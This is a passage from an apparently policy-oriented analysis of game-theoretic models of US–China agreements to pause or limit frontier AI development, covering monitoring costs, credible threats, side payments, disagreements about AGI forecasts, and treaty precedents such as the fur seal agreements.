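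Norway's payment rule offers a partial remedy. Guyana earned less if it cleared more forest, so it couldn't increase its income by doing so during the agreement. A deal on AI could likewise pay the sceptic less as its frontier training grew, and nothing above a set limit. That would protect the believer after signing, but a sceptic that expected an offer could still build up its laboratories first to get better terms. The believer could reduce this incentive by basing the limit on how much training the sceptic was doing before anyone proposed a deal. The believer would also have to be willing to refuse a deal if the sceptic had expanded since then, which is difficult for a government that expects to lose 60 if its rival succeeds.

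## What a game model of an AI pause implies when one side has little at stake

When two rival states trade limits on AI, each holds back because the other would otherwise start building again, so the deal depends on threats that both would carry out. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan works out when such threats can sustain a pause on frontier AI. Gan assumes that both countries want to control the technology, but the same formulas can also be applied when one of them doesn't.

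### Four payoffs for two rivals

The model has a leader and a follower, and each chooses whether to pause or advance. Y is what a country gains from surviving, whoever controls advanced AI. Z is the extra value of full control, and χ is the share of control the country expects if both pause or both advance. Advancing reduces a country's payoff by c, and pausing reduces it by d. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys both Y and Z is p₀ if nobody advances, p₁ if one country does and p₂ if both do. These probabilities are separate from p, the probability that AGI arrives and matters.

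In Gan's baseline, both countries have Y = 1, Z = 4, χ = ½, c = 0.8 and d = 0.2. The catastrophe probabilities are 10%, 20% and 40%.

| Outcome for a country | Formula | Baseline payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause (C) | (1 − p₀)(Y + χZ) − d | 2.5 |
| It advances and its rival doesn't respond (T) | (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − c | 3.2 |
| Both race (R) | (1 − p₂)(Y + χZ) − c | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances (S) | (1 − p₁)Y − d | 0.6 |

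For example, if both countries pause, a country has a 90% chance of keeping its survival value of 1 and getting half the control value of 4. That is worth 2.7, or 2.5 after the cost of pausing. The units are arbitrary and can't be compared with those of the illustration. Gan says no evidence guides the choice of Y and Z.

The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. A country does better by advancing both when its rival pauses (3.2 against 2.5) and when its rival advances (1.0 against 0.6), so without an agreement both race and each gets 1.0. If both paused, each would get 1.5 more, with 0.9 coming from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from lower costs.

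### Why the side that gains least limits the monitoring

A pause also needs monitoring, because each country would gain by advancing in secret. If one country cheats and its rival finds out in time and resumes building, the two end up in a race. The cheating country gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if its rival catches it. The expected gain and loss are equal when the chance of being caught is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%, so monitoring can deter cheating even if it misses most attempts.

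The amount of monitoring needed depends on the response window, the time a country has to act before its rival's secret advance becomes decisive. With a 12-month window, inspectors must work intensively enough to detect an ongoing violation at a rate of 0.032 per month. Gan sets the price of monitoring so that this level costs each country 0.86.

Both countries bear the cost of the same intensity of monitoring, and neither will accept a cost greater than its gain from the pause. The maximum intensity therefore depends on the country whose gain is smaller relative to its monitoring cost. In the baseline, both countries refuse to go above 0.056 findings a month, the rate at which the cost of monitoring would equal the entire gain of 1.5.

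Transfers between the countries, which Gan leaves out, could raise this limit. Suppose inspections harm one country twice as much as the other, perhaps because it has more secrets near its data centres. That country would lose 1.72 to gain 1.5, so it would refuse the pause, although the other country would still come out 0.64 ahead. If the other country transferred between 0.22 and 0.64 to it, both would gain from the pause.

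### The clock and unequal shares of control

The "clock" in the title refers to the shrinking response window. The follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because most of its progress comes from absorbing the leader's advances, and there is less to absorb as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so the follower would need 8.6 months to catch up if it began to cheat after 12 months, and only 5.7 if it began after 24.

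A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring. In the baseline, the window falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9, and monitoring then costs more than the countries are willing to pay. Halving the assumed price of monitoring delays this point to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out a pause from the start.

Gan also tests what happens when the countries expect unequal shares of control:

| Leader's expected share of control | Shortest workable window (months) | Month when support for the pause ends |
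|---|---|---|
| 45% | 5.4 | 25.7 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| 55% | 8.9 | 10.8 |
| 60% | 11.2 | 2.9 |

When the leader expects a larger share, the follower gets less from both the pause and an open race. A successful secret advance would still give the follower full control, so it is more tempted to cheat. It also gains less from the agreement, so it will pay for less monitoring. Even a modest advantage for the leader therefore eliminates most of the time the pause could have lasted.

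This test covers only one kind of unequal stakes, in which the follower expects less control but wants it as much as ever. A follower that wants control less makes a mutual pause easier to sustain, up to a point. If its Z falls from 4 to 3 and the shares stay equal, it gains only 0.35 from a successful secret advance and loses 1.35 if caught, so a 21% chance of detection is enough to deter it. The workable window falls to about 4.6 months, and the pause can last until roughly month 30.

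### A follower with no interest in control

Gan requires Z to be above zero for both countries. Setting it to zero for the follower is a new calculation that does not appear in the study, and so is the change from 4 to 3 above. With everything else at the baseline, the follower's payoffs become:

- both pause: 0.9 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.7
- it waits while the leader advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6
- it advances alone: 0.8 × 1 − 0.8 = 0
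- both race: 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 = −0.2

The follower now pauses whatever the leader does, because advancing costs money and adds danger without getting it anything it wants. The leader can count on this, so it advances, which gives it 3.2 instead of the 2.5 it would get by pausing.

A mutual pause would lower the leader's payoff by 0.7 and raise the follower's by 0.1. The follower would pay at most 0.1 for it, so no payment could make both better off. Cheaper monitoring wouldn't help, since the pause would lower their combined payoff by 0.6 even without monitoring costs. The follower can't offer its own restraint either, because the leader already gets that without a deal (see "What a promise is worth from a state that is not racing").

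This follower is indifferent to control, and it gains from a pause only because it expects the leader's advance to raise the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 20%. A government that thought AGI was a fantasy would put all three risks at zero. It would get 0.8 whether or not the leader paused, so it would offer nothing for a pause.

The follower could still make a deal possible by giving up some control. In the model, the leader gets 2.5 from a pause because it ends up with only half of the control, while the follower holds the other half and places no value on it. If the follower gave up its entire half, the leader would get 4.3 from the pause, which is 1.1 more than it gets by advancing alone. The leader would need only about 69% of the control to prefer pausing. The follower might, for example, accept American leadership in deciding when and how development restarts. Lax and Sebenius recommend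 this sort of trade. But the leader would have to believe that the follower would still defer to it years later, when control of AGI might look much more valuable.

### When a threat to resume racing is credible

Suppose the follower discovers that the leader has broken the pause. It can resume its own programme, which gives it R, or keep waiting, which gives it S. Its threat to resume is credible only if R is larger than S. With Gan's formulas, this means:

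(1 − p₂)χZ > c − d + (p₂ − p₁)Y

The left side is the control the follower would win back by racing, allowing for the chance that nobody survives the race. The right side is the added cost of racing plus the added danger to everything else the follower values. With the baseline numbers, the condition is 0.3Z > 0.8, so Z must exceed about 2.67.

| Follower's Z | Both pause | Advances alone | Both race | Waits | Response if the leader advances |
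|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.6 | waits |
| 1 | 1.15 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | waits |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | waits |
| 3 | 2.05 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | races |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | races |

Below 2.67, the follower cannot enforce reciprocity. It may want the leader to pause and may have inspectors who would spot any violation immediately, but the leader knows that their report would have no consequences. More monitoring would therefore not deter the leader from violating the pause.

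As the follower's interest in control declines from 4 towards 2.67, the pause becomes easier to sustain because the follower is less tempted to cheat. Just below 2.67, the follower's threat abruptly disappears, and the leader has no reason to keep its side of the bargain. A government that plays down its interest in AGI to reassure its rival could therefore go too far and weaken its ability to hold the rival to the agreement.

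A follower that can't threaten the leader may still be able to pay it to pause. Without a deal, the follower waits while the leader advances, so a pause raises the follower's payoff from 0.6 to 0.7 + 0.45Z. The follower's gain exceeds the leader's loss of 0.7 once Z is above about 1.33. A follower with a Z of 2 gains 1.0, so any payment between 0.7 and 1.0 would suit both countries. Paying in instalments would also replace the missing threat, since the follower could stop paying without having to build anything. However, the joint gain from such a deal never exceeds 0.6, and monitoring at Gan's baseline intensity lowers each country's payoff by 0.86, so the deal would work only if monitoring lowered payoffs much less.

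Greater danger can also make a threat less credible, even when the country making it badly wants control. Gan replaces the baseline risks with those of the scenario behind the model, in which a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would rather let the follower cheat than join such a race. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the leader's threat to race becomes credible after 6.1 months. At the baseline price of monitoring, the countries can sustain the pause only from then until month 10.4.

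### When the follower would pay the leader to pause

With Z at zero, the follower gains too little from a pause because a lone advance is only moderately dangerous. Raising p₁ makes a lone advance worse for both countries, so the leader loses less from pausing (1.7 − 5p₁) and the follower gains more (p₁ − 0.1).

| Risk if only the leader advances (p₁) | Leader's loss from pausing | Follower's gain | Outcome |
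|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7 | 0.1 | leader advances |
| 30% | 0.2 | 0.2 | a payment of 0.2 just works |
| 32% | 0.1 | 0.22 | follower pays between 0.1 and 0.22 |
| 34% | 0 | 0.24 | leader is indifferent |
| above 34% | none | above 0.24 | leader pauses unpaid |

Between about 30% and 34%, a deal exists in which the country that doesn't care about control pays the one that does. This reverses the original claim, in which the believer pays the sceptic to hold back. Here the sceptic is the follower, and it has to pay the leader for safety because only the leader is creating the danger.

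The range is narrow partly because Gan's baseline makes survival worth only a quarter as much as control. Many governments would presumably value survival more. If p₁ is back at 20% and both countries value survival equally, at Y, the leader loses 0.8 − 0.1Y by pausing and the follower gains 0.1Y. The follower's gain is enough to cover the leader's loss once Y reaches 4, the value the leader puts on control. Once Y reaches 8, the leader loses nothing by pausing and needs no compensation. Disagreement about the value of survival could therefore matter as much as disagreement about AGI.

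The deal also depends on the follower believing in the danger. Suppose the leader puts p₁ at 32%, and the follower puts the risks with and without the leader's advance at only a quarter of the leader's estimates. The follower's gain then falls from 0.22 to 0.055, too little to cover the leader's loss of 0.1. A government that is sceptical about control might still pay if it is worried about accidents, but would not if it is sceptical about both (see "When the gains rest on a disagreement about facts").

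### How a RAND model changes with unequal stakes

The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues assumes the rivals have more in common. Both countries receive the same payoffs, hold the same beliefs about benefits and risks, and know that one of them will build AGI. Once the shared danger c exceeds the expected advantage from accelerating alone, mutual restraint is stable, but so is a mutual race. The countries then face a coordination problem, because each will hold back only if it trusts the other to do the same.

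Suppose the follower doesn't care who builds AGI first but fears the shared danger as much as the leader does. Accelerating now brings it nothing. If it also costs even a little, the follower keeps to the baseline pace whatever the leader does, and the leader can decide as if it had no rival. With an expected advantage of 2 for the leader, there are three possibilities:

- If c is below 1, the leader accelerates, and the follower's fear of the danger is too small to pay for restraint.
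- If c is between 1 and 2, the follower can pay the leader to hold back.
- If c is above 2, the leader holds back unpaid.

Gan's formulas produce the same pattern. The pattern also means that the coordination problem depends on both countries wanting to be first. When the danger is large enough, having an indifferent follower removes the problem, because the leader has no race to fear. At intermediate levels of danger, the follower's indifference helps less, because the follower can't deter the leader by threatening to speed up.

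Abraham and colleagues also model a longer race, in which AGI might arrive in any round and the countries earn ordinary returns from AI until it does. A country that thinks AGI has only a 2% chance of arriving in each round gives almost no weight to who will get it first, and mainly chooses the pace that earns more in the meantime. So a government with no interest in AGI might still accelerate for those returns. Abraham and colleagues list unequal payoffs and differing perceptions among the extensions their model still needs.

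### Racing towards a disaster that both sides fear

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the bleaker conclusion that making the possible disaster worse does not discourage rivals with equal stakes from deploying AGI. Each country assumes that if it waits, its rival will deploy. It then faces the same risk of disaster either way, so the risk does not affect its choice.

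Suppose deploying costs 1 and has an even chance of being safe. If it is safe, the first country to deploy gets the whole prize, worth V. If it isn't, both countries lose 10. The expected value of deploying first is 0.5V − 5 − 1, and that of coming second is −5. Each country therefore wants to go first if V is above 2, but deploying has a positive expected value only if V is above 12. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region" because the countries race to deploy a technology that they expect to leave them worse off.

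That region disappears if one rival puts no value on the prize. That rival would lose 1 by deploying and gain nothing, so it never tries to go first. The other country can then compare deploying with a future in which nobody deploys, and it waits unless V is above 12. In this model, a rival's indifference makes the country that values AGI more careful, but only if that country knows about it.

The one exception comes from the "saviour premium" that Tan adds for a country that thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. If the indifferent country expects its own system to be safe with probability 50% and its rival's with probability 30%, going first reduces its expected loss by 0.2 × 10 = 2. This is more than the deployment cost of 1, so if it expects its rival to deploy, it will try to deploy first even though it doesn't want the prize. Predicting whether a government will stay out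 of a race therefore requires knowing how far it trusts its rival's laboratories, as well as how much it values AGI.

### A leader that wants security and a leader that wants control

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They assume, as supporters of a race usually do, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. A race would then risk a pre-emptive attack by the losing side, loss of control over the system, and a dangerous concentration of power inside the winning country. A state that understood these risks would want to hold back if its rival did too.

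In Katzke and Futerman's numerical example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should hold back if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This is why they think verification could work even if it were far from perfect. The result depends on both states seeing how much they would lose in a race. A state that thought a race was almost as good as mutual restraint would have less reason to accept even light inspections.

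They also conclude that the United States would have no reason to race a rival that has not "woken up" to superintelligence. Gan's formulas imply the opposite: if the follower is indifferent, the leader takes advantage of this and advances alone.

The disagreement comes from different assumptions about what the leader wants. Katzke and Futerman assume that states seek security, while Gan's leader values full control twice as much as half control. If Gan's leader wanted only to avoid domination, full control would be worth no more to it than half. Advancing alone would then give it 0.8 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.6, less than the 2.5 it gets from a pause. It would pause without payment, because an indifferent follower poses no threat.

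The model by Roussel and colleagues allows a third possibility, in which the leader wants full control but can pause without changing its odds of winning. If the state behind doesn't care who wins, it has no reason to race during the pause, so "Subversion" can't occur. With the same setting for technological uncertainty as before, a leader with at least an 81% chance of winning then pauses however little harm a catastrophe would do. A leader that is only level with its rival pauses if losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good.

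An indifferent rival therefore makes restraint more likely when the leader mainly fears losing or expects to win even after a pause. It makes restraint less likely when the leader wants control and would have to share it. Katzke and Futerman give an example of a leader who fears losing. The United States is close to superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't, and it considers that just as bad as losing control, so it builds. If it became convinced that China was uninterested and lowered the 20% estimate to 5%, it would stop by the same reasoning, without any agreement or payment.

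## When the gains rest on a disagreement about facts

The sceptic in the illustration would accept 5 for its restraint because it puts the chance that AGI will arrive and matter at 2%. A government that agreed with the believer's 50% but valued its freedom to build at 4 instead of 100 would also accept 5, since half of 4 equals 2% of 100. The believer would pay either government up to 57. But the sceptic's price depends on a forecast that may be wrong.

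### Wanting AGI less and expecting it less

Economists usually count a trade as an improvement if both sides want it. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) object in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* that it matters why they want it. Suppose two people each have an apple and a banana. One likes apples twice as much as bananas, and the other has the opposite taste. They swap, and each ends up with two of their favourite fruit. Now suppose two people each bet a dollar on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel a year from now. One puts the chance at two-thirds and the other at one-third, so both expect to profit.

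The same equations describe the fruit swap and the oil bet. But nobody can be mistaken about liking apples, while at most one of the bettors can have the odds right, because no single probability would make both of them want the bet.

Paid restraint is partly a bet of this kind. At a price of 31, the believer ends up 86 ahead and the sceptic 72 behind if AGI arrives and matters. If it doesn't, the believer ends up 34 behind and the sceptic 28 ahead. In a pure bet, one side's winnings would equal the other's losses. Here the results add up to 14 if AGI matters, because the harm prevented exceeds the benefit given up. They add up to −6 if it doesn't, because both sides paid the fixed cost for nothing.

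Most of the gain would disappear if the two states agreed on a forecast. If they met halfway, at 26%, the seller would want at least 29 and the buyer would pay at most 28.2, so there would be no deal. If the sceptical seller instead accepted the buyer's forecast of 50%, the range of acceptable prices would shrink from 5–57 to 53–57, so 48 of the original gain of 52 came from the disagreement. With a shared forecast, a deal is possible only above 30%, and even if both states were certain of AGI, the range would be just 14 wide.

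The government that values its freedom to build at 4 is a much safer seller. If both sides put the probability at 26%, it would want about 4 and the believer would still pay 28.2. A deal is possible at any shared probability above about 5%. A buyer should therefore find out why a seller would accept so little.

### Why the disagreement might not last

Two theorems from economics suggest that the gap between 2% and 50% could close once the governments start talking. Both rely on common knowledge. Two people have common knowledge of something if both know it, each knows the other knows it, and so on without end.

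Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people who start from the same prior, meaning the probability they hold before seeing any evidence, cannot have common knowledge that their current estimates differ. This is true even if each has evidence the other hasn't seen. If it were common knowledge that the believer's estimate is 50% and the sceptic's is 2%, the believer's estimate would be 50% in every situation consistent with what the two commonly know, whatever its private evidence. Its average across those situations would therefore also be 50%, and by the same reasoning the sceptic's would be 2%. But two governments with the same prior must get the same average over the same situations, so their estimates can't be commonly known to differ.

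Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Each person tosses it once in private, and one gets heads and the other tails. If both started out thinking every bias equally likely, the one who saw heads now puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two-thirds, and the other puts it at one-third. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to one-half. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, they may have to exchange revised estimates several times before they agree.

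Two sides can know each other's estimates and still disagree, as in an example Aumann gives where one side isn't sure that the other knows its estimate. Governments that learn each other's views through spying could easily be in this position. Formal talks would bring them closer to common knowledge.

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, applied similar reasoning to trade. They showed that new private information gives people no reason to trade if:

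- they are averse to risk;
- they have already made every trade that their earlier beliefs and tastes made worthwhile;
- they agree on how to interpret new evidence, even if they disagree about the question it bears on;
- it is common knowledge that the trade is possible and that everyone accepts it.

When these conditions hold, the only reason to trade is the hope of a favourable bet, and the other side's willingness to take the bet suggests that it isn't favourable. Milton Harris named this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

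Milgrom and Stokey work through a one-dollar bet. A signal takes a value from 1 to 5, and each bettor learns only roughly what it is. When it is 3, one bettor knows that it is 3 or 4, the other knows that it is 2 or 3, and each gives itself a two-in-three chance of winning. Naive bettors would shake hands. More careful ones would reason as follows:

1. If the signal were 1, the second bettor would know it and refuse, because it would probably lose.
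2. So if the first bettor had learned "1 or 2" and found the second willing, the signal would have to be 2, at which the first would probably lose. It would refuse too.
3. For similar reasons, the second bettor would refuse after learning "4 or 5".
4. The only signal at which both accept is 3, and at 3 the odds are even.

If they dislike risk even slightly, neither will bet.

The theorem does not rule out a deal over AGI. The United States and China have never traded on their different forecasts, so they haven't used up the gains from their existing beliefs. Restraint also prevents harm, unlike a dollar bet, but the reasoning about what an offer implies still applies.

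### What an offer reveals

A sceptic that receives a generous offer for its restraint may wonder what the believer knows. Suppose it thinks the believer would be nine times as likely to make such an offer if AGI were coming, because the believer's officials would have seen evidence in their country's laboratories. Bayes' rule then raises the sceptic's estimate from 2% to about 16%, and the lowest price it would accept from 5 to about 18.5. It would still accept 31, and would refuse only if it thought the offer at least 19 times as likely if AGI were coming. It would refuse an offer of 10 at a ratio of just under 4, although a smaller offer is also weaker evidence that the believer is alarmed.

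Negotiating could therefore make restraint require much larger concessions, even if a deal remains possible. Sebenius recommends trading on different forecasts, but he also helped to identify this problem. *Don't Bet on It* (Geanakoplos and Sebenius 1982) models two people with the same prior who discuss whether a proposed bet is acceptable. The discussion alone reveals enough of their private information to make the bet unacceptable.

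How much the sceptic learns from the offer depends on what else could explain it. If the sceptic suspects that the believer mainly wants to protect its lead, it will learn little about AGI. Chinese suspicion of American calls to slow down (see "Applying the argument to the United States and China") could therefore limit what China demands in return for restraint, though it would also make China less willing to sign any agreement.

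The sceptic can mislead the believer too. It could claim to see a 30% chance of AGI, which would let it demand 33 and make it seem more likely to build. The believer could test the claim by offering, as part of the payment, a choice between 20 now and 100 if AGI arrives and matters. A state that really saw a 30% chance would value the later payment at 30 and choose it. The sceptic would value it at only 2, so it would give up 18 by choosing it to keep up the bluff.

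### Whether reasonable governments can start from different priors

Aumann's theorem assumes a shared prior. The economist John Harsanyi defended this assumption by arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists allow people to differ in their tastes but not in their probabilities, when the standard theory derives both from each person's choices. If Morris is right, a government can put the chance of AGI at 2%, hear everything its rival knows, and reasonably stay far below 50%.

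Morris also argues that a shared prior would prevent rational people from disagreeing publicly, though they seem to do so all the time. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, replies that the shared prior may not be the problem, because Aumann's proof relies on four further assumptions. These include common knowledge of which prior the two people share and common knowledge that both update on evidence by the standard rule. Weakening any one of the four lets people with the same prior disagree openly, and rival governments would struggle to satisfy even one.

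Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon priors require origin disputes*, defends shared priors in another way. Someone who holds an unusual prior should think about where it came from. If it came from a gene for optimism, the person could consistently keep it only by believing that they would have had a different gene if the facts had been different. Similarly, a government that traced its doubts about AGI to its officials' training would have to believe that the training would have been different had AGI been more likely, which is implausible. But few governments examine their assumptions so closely, and there is no record of past AGIs from which to calculate the odds, so different priors will probably persist for some time.

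New evidence can even widen the gap between the two forecasts. Milgrom and Stokey show that once people have made all their worthwhile trades, a public announcement gives them a reason to trade again only if they disagree about what it means. Suppose a new model passes a difficult scientific exam. The believer raises its estimate from 50% to 60%, while the sceptic dismisses the result as good test-taking and stays at 2%. The bargaining range then widens from 52 to 64.

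Morris shows in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information* that when two people have different priors and each also has private information, there can be a middle range of odds at which neither will take either side of a bet. Two governments that disagree about AGI could therefore turn down terms that look attractive by their own estimates, because each worries about what the other knows.

### When a deal that both sides want is an improvement

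Even if both governments want a deal, other people may not have good reason to welcome it. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) criticises the principle that society should prefer whatever all its members prefer. Mongin thinks their agreement carries no weight if they have conflicting reasons for it, and calls this spurious unanimity. He doesn't assume anyone is irrational. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) attributes impossibility results about combining people's preferences to cases in which differences in taste and in belief cancel out.

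Gilboa and colleagues propose a milder remedy. They would count a trade as an improvement if everyone it affects wants it and there is some single probability at which they would all still want it. Nobody has to hold that probability. In their example, a computer scientist puts her start-up's chance of success at 90% but doesn't want to risk her own $1 million. An investor who sees only a 30% chance, but doesn't mind risk, puts up the money in return for half of the $10 million profit. The deal doesn't depend on their disagreement, since both would still want it if they shared her forecast.

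Applied to the illustration, this test gives the following results:

| Deal | Shared probabilities at which both states gain |
|---|---|
| Only the sceptic stops, for 10 | none |
| Only the sceptic stops, for 31 | none |
| Only the sceptic stops, for 45 | 40% to 42% |
| Only the sceptic stops, for 55 | 48% to 52% |
| Mutual limits, with a transfer of 4.8 to the sceptic | above 39% |

If the sceptic comes to agree with the believer, paid restraint still makes sense only at prices above 33. Any price the believer would call cheap is too low, so the deals in which a sceptic's restraint is a bargain are exactly those that only the disagreement supports. Mutual limits with a transfer produce a much smaller joint gain by the states' own estimates, but they still make sense after the sceptic comes to agree.

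Two governments can bet against each other without anyone's approval, but they should still care about the test because no court will hold them to a deal that one of them has come to regret. Suppose the believer pays the sceptic 45 in instalments and their forecasts converge early. If they converge on 41%, both will want to continue. At 50% the sceptic will want more money, and at 30% the believer will want to stop paying.

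A deal that fails the test isn't necessarily bad. In *Utilitarian Aggregation*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler discuss two people who agree to a duel because they hold opposite beliefs about it. They argue that the duellists' agreement gives society no reason to favour the duel, but they don't argue that it should not take place. A deal on AGI could likewise be worth having for reasons that neither government gives.

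Gilboa and colleagues describe a stricter test by Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, under which a situation is inefficient only if, at every probability between the two sides' estimates, some alternative would be better for everyone. In the illustration, that means every probability from 2% to 50%. Below 15%, neither paid restraint nor mutual limits can leave both states better off, but at higher probabilities mutual limits would. The test therefore classifies the no-deal outcome as neither efficient nor inefficient.

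A government may also be unable to settle on a probability for AGI. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, suggest that the single-probability test may be too narrow for people in that position. Ambiguity can also prevent a deal. Suppose both sides judge each offer by its worst case. A sceptic who thought the chance of AGI could be anywhere up to 30% would want 33, while a believer who thought it could be as low as 20% would pay at most 21.

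### Whether preventing a catastrophe makes a deal more than a bet

Unlike a bet on the price of oil, which doesn't affect the price, a deal over AGI changes what gets built, so it can prevent harm whichever side has the better forecast. In the illustration, however, restraint prevents a harm of 120 by giving up a benefit of 100, so it creates only 20 units of value if AGI matters. The two states' fixed costs reduce that to 14.

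The result changes if part of the harm would come from an accident that also hurt the state that built the AGI. If this is true of half the harm, as assumed before, the sceptic's V falls from 100 to 40, and its restraint creates 80 units of value if AGI matters. At a shared probability of 26%, the seller would want 13.4 and the buyer would pay up to 28.2. The price of 31, which no shared probability could justify before, now suits both states at any shared probability from 28% to 70%. If both held the believer's 50%, the range of acceptable prices would be 34 wide, compared with about 53 under their original beliefs. About two-thirds of the gain would therefore remain without the disagreement.

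A catastrophe would also hurt people outside the two countries. Gilboa and colleagues count everyone whose situation a deal could change as involved in it, which for AGI might mean most of the world. People who mainly feared an accident would support the sceptic's restraint, but a country that had hoped to buy the sceptic's AI might not.

Paying a rival to hold back doesn't remove the danger from the believer's own laboratories, so a government worried about catastrophe from any source would gain more from limits on both sides.

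Catastrophes can also make the test too easy to pass. Gilboa and colleagues admit that any trade would pass if they added a scenario in which it brought everyone eternal bliss, even if both sides thought that scenario impossible. Similarly, someone could defend almost any AI deal by describing an extinction that it would prevent. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong avoid this by considering only probabilities between those that the parties hold. Preventing a catastrophe should therefore count in a deal's favour only if at least one of the governments thinks the catastrophe possible, or if there is evidence that both are wrong to dismiss it.

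### Terms that depend on what AI turns out to do

The two states could also make the contract's terms depend on the facts they disagree about. De Clippel, Fanning and Rozen (2020), in *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information*, study negotiators whose private information becomes public or verifiable by the time they carry out the contract. They describe equilibria in which the negotiators always reach agreement.

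Suppose the believer pays part of the price immediately and promises to pay more if AGI arrives and matters, provided the sceptic has kept its word. The table is based on the assumption that the immediate payment splits the gain evenly.

| Later payment if AGI matters | Range for the immediate payment | Joint gain | Sceptic's result if AGI matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 to 57 | 52 | −72 |
| 50 | 4 to 32 | 28 | −35 |
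| 100 | 3 to 7 | 4 | +2 |

With a later payment of 100, the sceptic loses nothing by being wrong, so its forecast no longer affects its price. The joint gain falls to 4, the same amount two believers would have shared. This protection removes nearly all of the gain, because the gain came from the sceptic's willingness to risk being wrong.

Contingent terms could also enlarge the bet. If the sceptic promised to pay the believer 100 if AGI turns out to matter, the joint gain would rise from 52 to 100 by their own estimates, without preventing any more harm. Negotiators who sought only to maximise the joint gain would end up betting on AGI instead of agreeing to limit it.

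But insuring the sceptic makes it more likely to keep its promise. A sceptic that had already received 31 and then came to share the believer's 50% estimate would expect to gain 50 by breaking its word. If it were instead due 100 for keeping its word, it would have little reason to start building. The believer, however, might then break the deal, because it would owe the money just when AGI might have made it strong enough not to pay. Forethought points out that reputational damage and one-off sanctions won't deter a country from breaking a deal if doing so would bring it decisive power.

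Both sides would also need to agree on when the payment is due, which is hard without a shared definition of AGI. A measured trigger, such as a model's success at a specified task, would be easier to check. Obligations can also depend on triggers, as in the treaty proposed in the South China Morning Post.

For wagers on moral questions, Forethought suggests choosing an AI model as arbiter and agreeing in advance on the question and on tests of the model's fairness. Two governments could try the same with a trigger for AGI. But Forethought expects the choice of model and wording to require its own negotiation. That negotiation would be tense if American or Chinese laboratories had built every suitable model.

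### Agreements made before anyone knows who will lead

Forethought's own proposals do not depend on disagreement about the odds. In its example of the United States and China sharing future resources, both countries expect one of them to become dominant and agree on each side's chances.

The gain from such a deal is largest when the race is close. With even odds, guaranteeing each country enough to give up the gamble leaves 9,800 of the 10,000 units of resources to divide. If one country has a 90% chance of winning, about 6,000 remain, and at 99%, fewer than 900. Forethought shows that the expected surplus can only shrink as evidence arrives, because it falls more when the odds become more lopsided than it rises when they become more even. If the countries would split the surplus evenly no matter when they made a deal, the one that is behind has more reason to want an early deal, and it can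 offer the leader a larger share to agree early.

Disagreement makes paid restraint attractive, but it can prevent a deal to share power. If each country were 95% sure that it would win, each would want a guarantee of about 6,300 units, and together they would need more than exists. So the confidence that leads two sides to agree on a war can also stop them from agreeing to share power.

The two kinds of deal also lead to different regrets. If a country agreed to share resources but would have won the race, it loses out in hindsight, though it didn't misjudge the odds. A country that accepted 5 in exchange for restraint and later concluded that AGI had always been likely would feel that it had misjudged them. Forethought compares early deals made without enough understanding to Russia's voucher privatisation in the 1990s, when most citizens sold their shares of national wealth for trivial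 sums.

Forethought suggests several safeguards against such mistakes, including a short first agreement with a commitment to renegotiate. The sceptic could sell its restraint for five years at a time and ask for more in return if its forecast changed. But whichever side was stronger at renewal would get better terms, and both might start racing as the expiry date approached.

Another safeguard is a clause that voids the deal if an agreed arbiter later finds that one party seriously misjudged the terms, given what it could have known when it signed. That would suit a sceptic worried about accepting too little in return for its restraint. The believer would have good reason to refuse, because the clause could release the sceptic just as AGI was proving important, when the sceptic's restraint would matter most.

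## What past agreements show about unequal valuations

Governments have often bargained over limits that mattered much more to one side than to the other. Five cases bear on the claim and the objection, although none concerned a technology that might never arrive. In the agreements on seal hunting and the ozone layer, one side paid the other to accept limits. In the nuclear arms talks that produced two agreements in 1972, each superpower made concessions on a different kind of weapon. The treaties on the seabed and on biological weapons banned things that at least one superpower hardly wanted.

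### Seal hunters who took a share of the harvest

Fur seals breed on a few islands in the North Pacific and spend most of the year at sea. In the early twentieth century, the United States, Russia and Japan held the breeding islands, while Canadian and Japanese crews hunted the seals in open water. Hunting at sea was wasteful because crews killed nursing females as readily as surplus young males, and many of the seals they shot sank before anyone could reach them. By 1911 the herds were a small fraction of their former size.

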